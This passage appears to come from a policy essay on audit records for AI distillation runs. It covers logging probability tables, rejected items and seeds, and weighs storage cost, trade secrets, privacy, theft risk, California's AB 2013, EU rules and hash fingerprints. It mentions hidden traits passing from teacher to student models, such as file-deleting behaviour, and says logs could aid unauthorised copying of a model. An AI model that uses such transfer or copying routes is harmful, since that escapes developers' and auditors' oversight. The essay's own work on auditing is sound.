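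With on-policy distillation, the developer has to save the student's texts during training, with the step at which the student wrote each one. The developer should also record the number of rejected texts by step, because a rising rejection rate can be a warning sign, as in the experiment with bears.

A developer who keeps both the teacher and the text doesn't need to log every probability table, because an auditor can recompute most of them. Logging the tables for a random 1% of positions would take 1.28 GB and let the auditor check the recomputed ones. If the logged and recomputed tables differed by more than rounding error, the auditor would know that the developer had supplied the wrong teacher, text or settings. The developer should log the probabilities as they were before any rescaling, so that the record also shows how much probability lay outside the top 32. If the developer drew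 table entries at random, as Google did for Gemma 3, the log needs to include those entries or everything required to repeat the draw.

Random seeds are worth recording even though rounding differences can prevent an exact repeat. The students of the file-deleting teachers varied so much from run to run that a single retraining could easily mislead an auditor. A developer should therefore budget for several small reruns, which could cost far more than the storage.

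### Cost, secrets, privacy and copying

Storage cost isn't much of an objection for a run of a billion tokens. It is more serious in pretraining, where top-32 tables for a trillion tokens would need 128 terabytes before backups. Logging only 1% of positions reduces that to 1.28 terabytes. Keeping all of the text is easier to justify because it takes far less space and is harder to regenerate.

A stronger objection is that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. Prompts and filter rules show what a company is trying to teach its models and how, which competitors would like to know. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California over AB 2013 in December 2025. It argued that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

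A federal judge refused to suspend California's AB 2013 for xAI in March 2026, finding that the company had relied on generalisations and hypotheticals, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports. An appeals court heard the case on 18 November but hadn't ruled by 28 November, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). California's lawyers argue that a high-level summary needn't reveal any particular secret. That defence works for AB 2013 but wouldn't work for a rule that made companies publish their prompts and filters.

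Companies have a weaker case for keeping the teacher model's name secret, because it reveals little about how they select their data. The European Commission already requires companies to disclose it for models on the market, partly so that they can find out whether others have distilled their models. A developer who had used a competitor's model without permission would prefer to withhold it.

Keeping rejected items is especially risky for privacy. OpenAI may train on people's ChatGPT conversations, depending on their settings, and it filters training data to reduce personal information. If a developer uses such conversations as prompts for a teacher, the distillation record will contain them. The rejected items could be more sensitive, because a privacy filter collects the material the developer was trying to remove. Some of it may also be illegal to keep. For those items, the developer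 could store only the prompt's number, the rule that rejected it and the date. An auditor could still see which prompts were missing and whether rejections were increasing, but couldn't check whether the filter had rejected the right items.

A log of a billion positions with top-32 probability tables would also be an excellent training set for someone copying the teacher without permission. Dubiński's student learned part of a random network's function from tables of this size on unrelated text, so a stolen log might also pass on abilities that the text doesn't show. Full distributions would be even more useful to a thief because they usually reveal the teacher's final hidden states as well.

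### Published summaries and private records

Most of these objections are much weaker if the developer keeps the record and lets an auditor examine it under supervision. The auditor could run checks on the developer's computers and take away only the results. A sample of 10,000 positions from the top-32 tables could be enough to find a trait as visible as the love of bears, but it takes up only 1.28 MB and would be of little use for copying a model. The file could still be stolen, and supervised access doesn't settle whether the developer may keep personal data.

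A public summary could safely add a short table listing the teacher's name and version, the base models, the signal, the loss, the number of tokens and any matched layers. Mistral and DeepSeek already publish several of these details. With the table, outside researchers would know which kinds of hidden transfer to test for, but they couldn't check the developer's account or search the training data for a trait.

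The EU has part of the legal framework for private access. Companies that sign the European Commission's code agree to provide documentation, and any additional information the AI Office needs for its work, under confidentiality rules. They also agree to keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after a model's release. But this covers descriptions of the training data, not the data itself. None of the three sets of rules requires a developer to keep the teacher checkpoint, rejected items or probability tables for a distillation run, so a developer could delete them before the AI Office can inspect them.

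An auditor also needs some assurance that nobody has edited the files since training. Signatories to the code must protect their documentation from "unintended alterations", which doesn't address deliberate ones. The developer could compute a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a file, and deposit it with a regulator when the run ends. A matching hash would show that the files hadn't changed since then, but not that they were complete or accurate, so the auditor would still have to recompute some of the probabilities and rerun part of the training.
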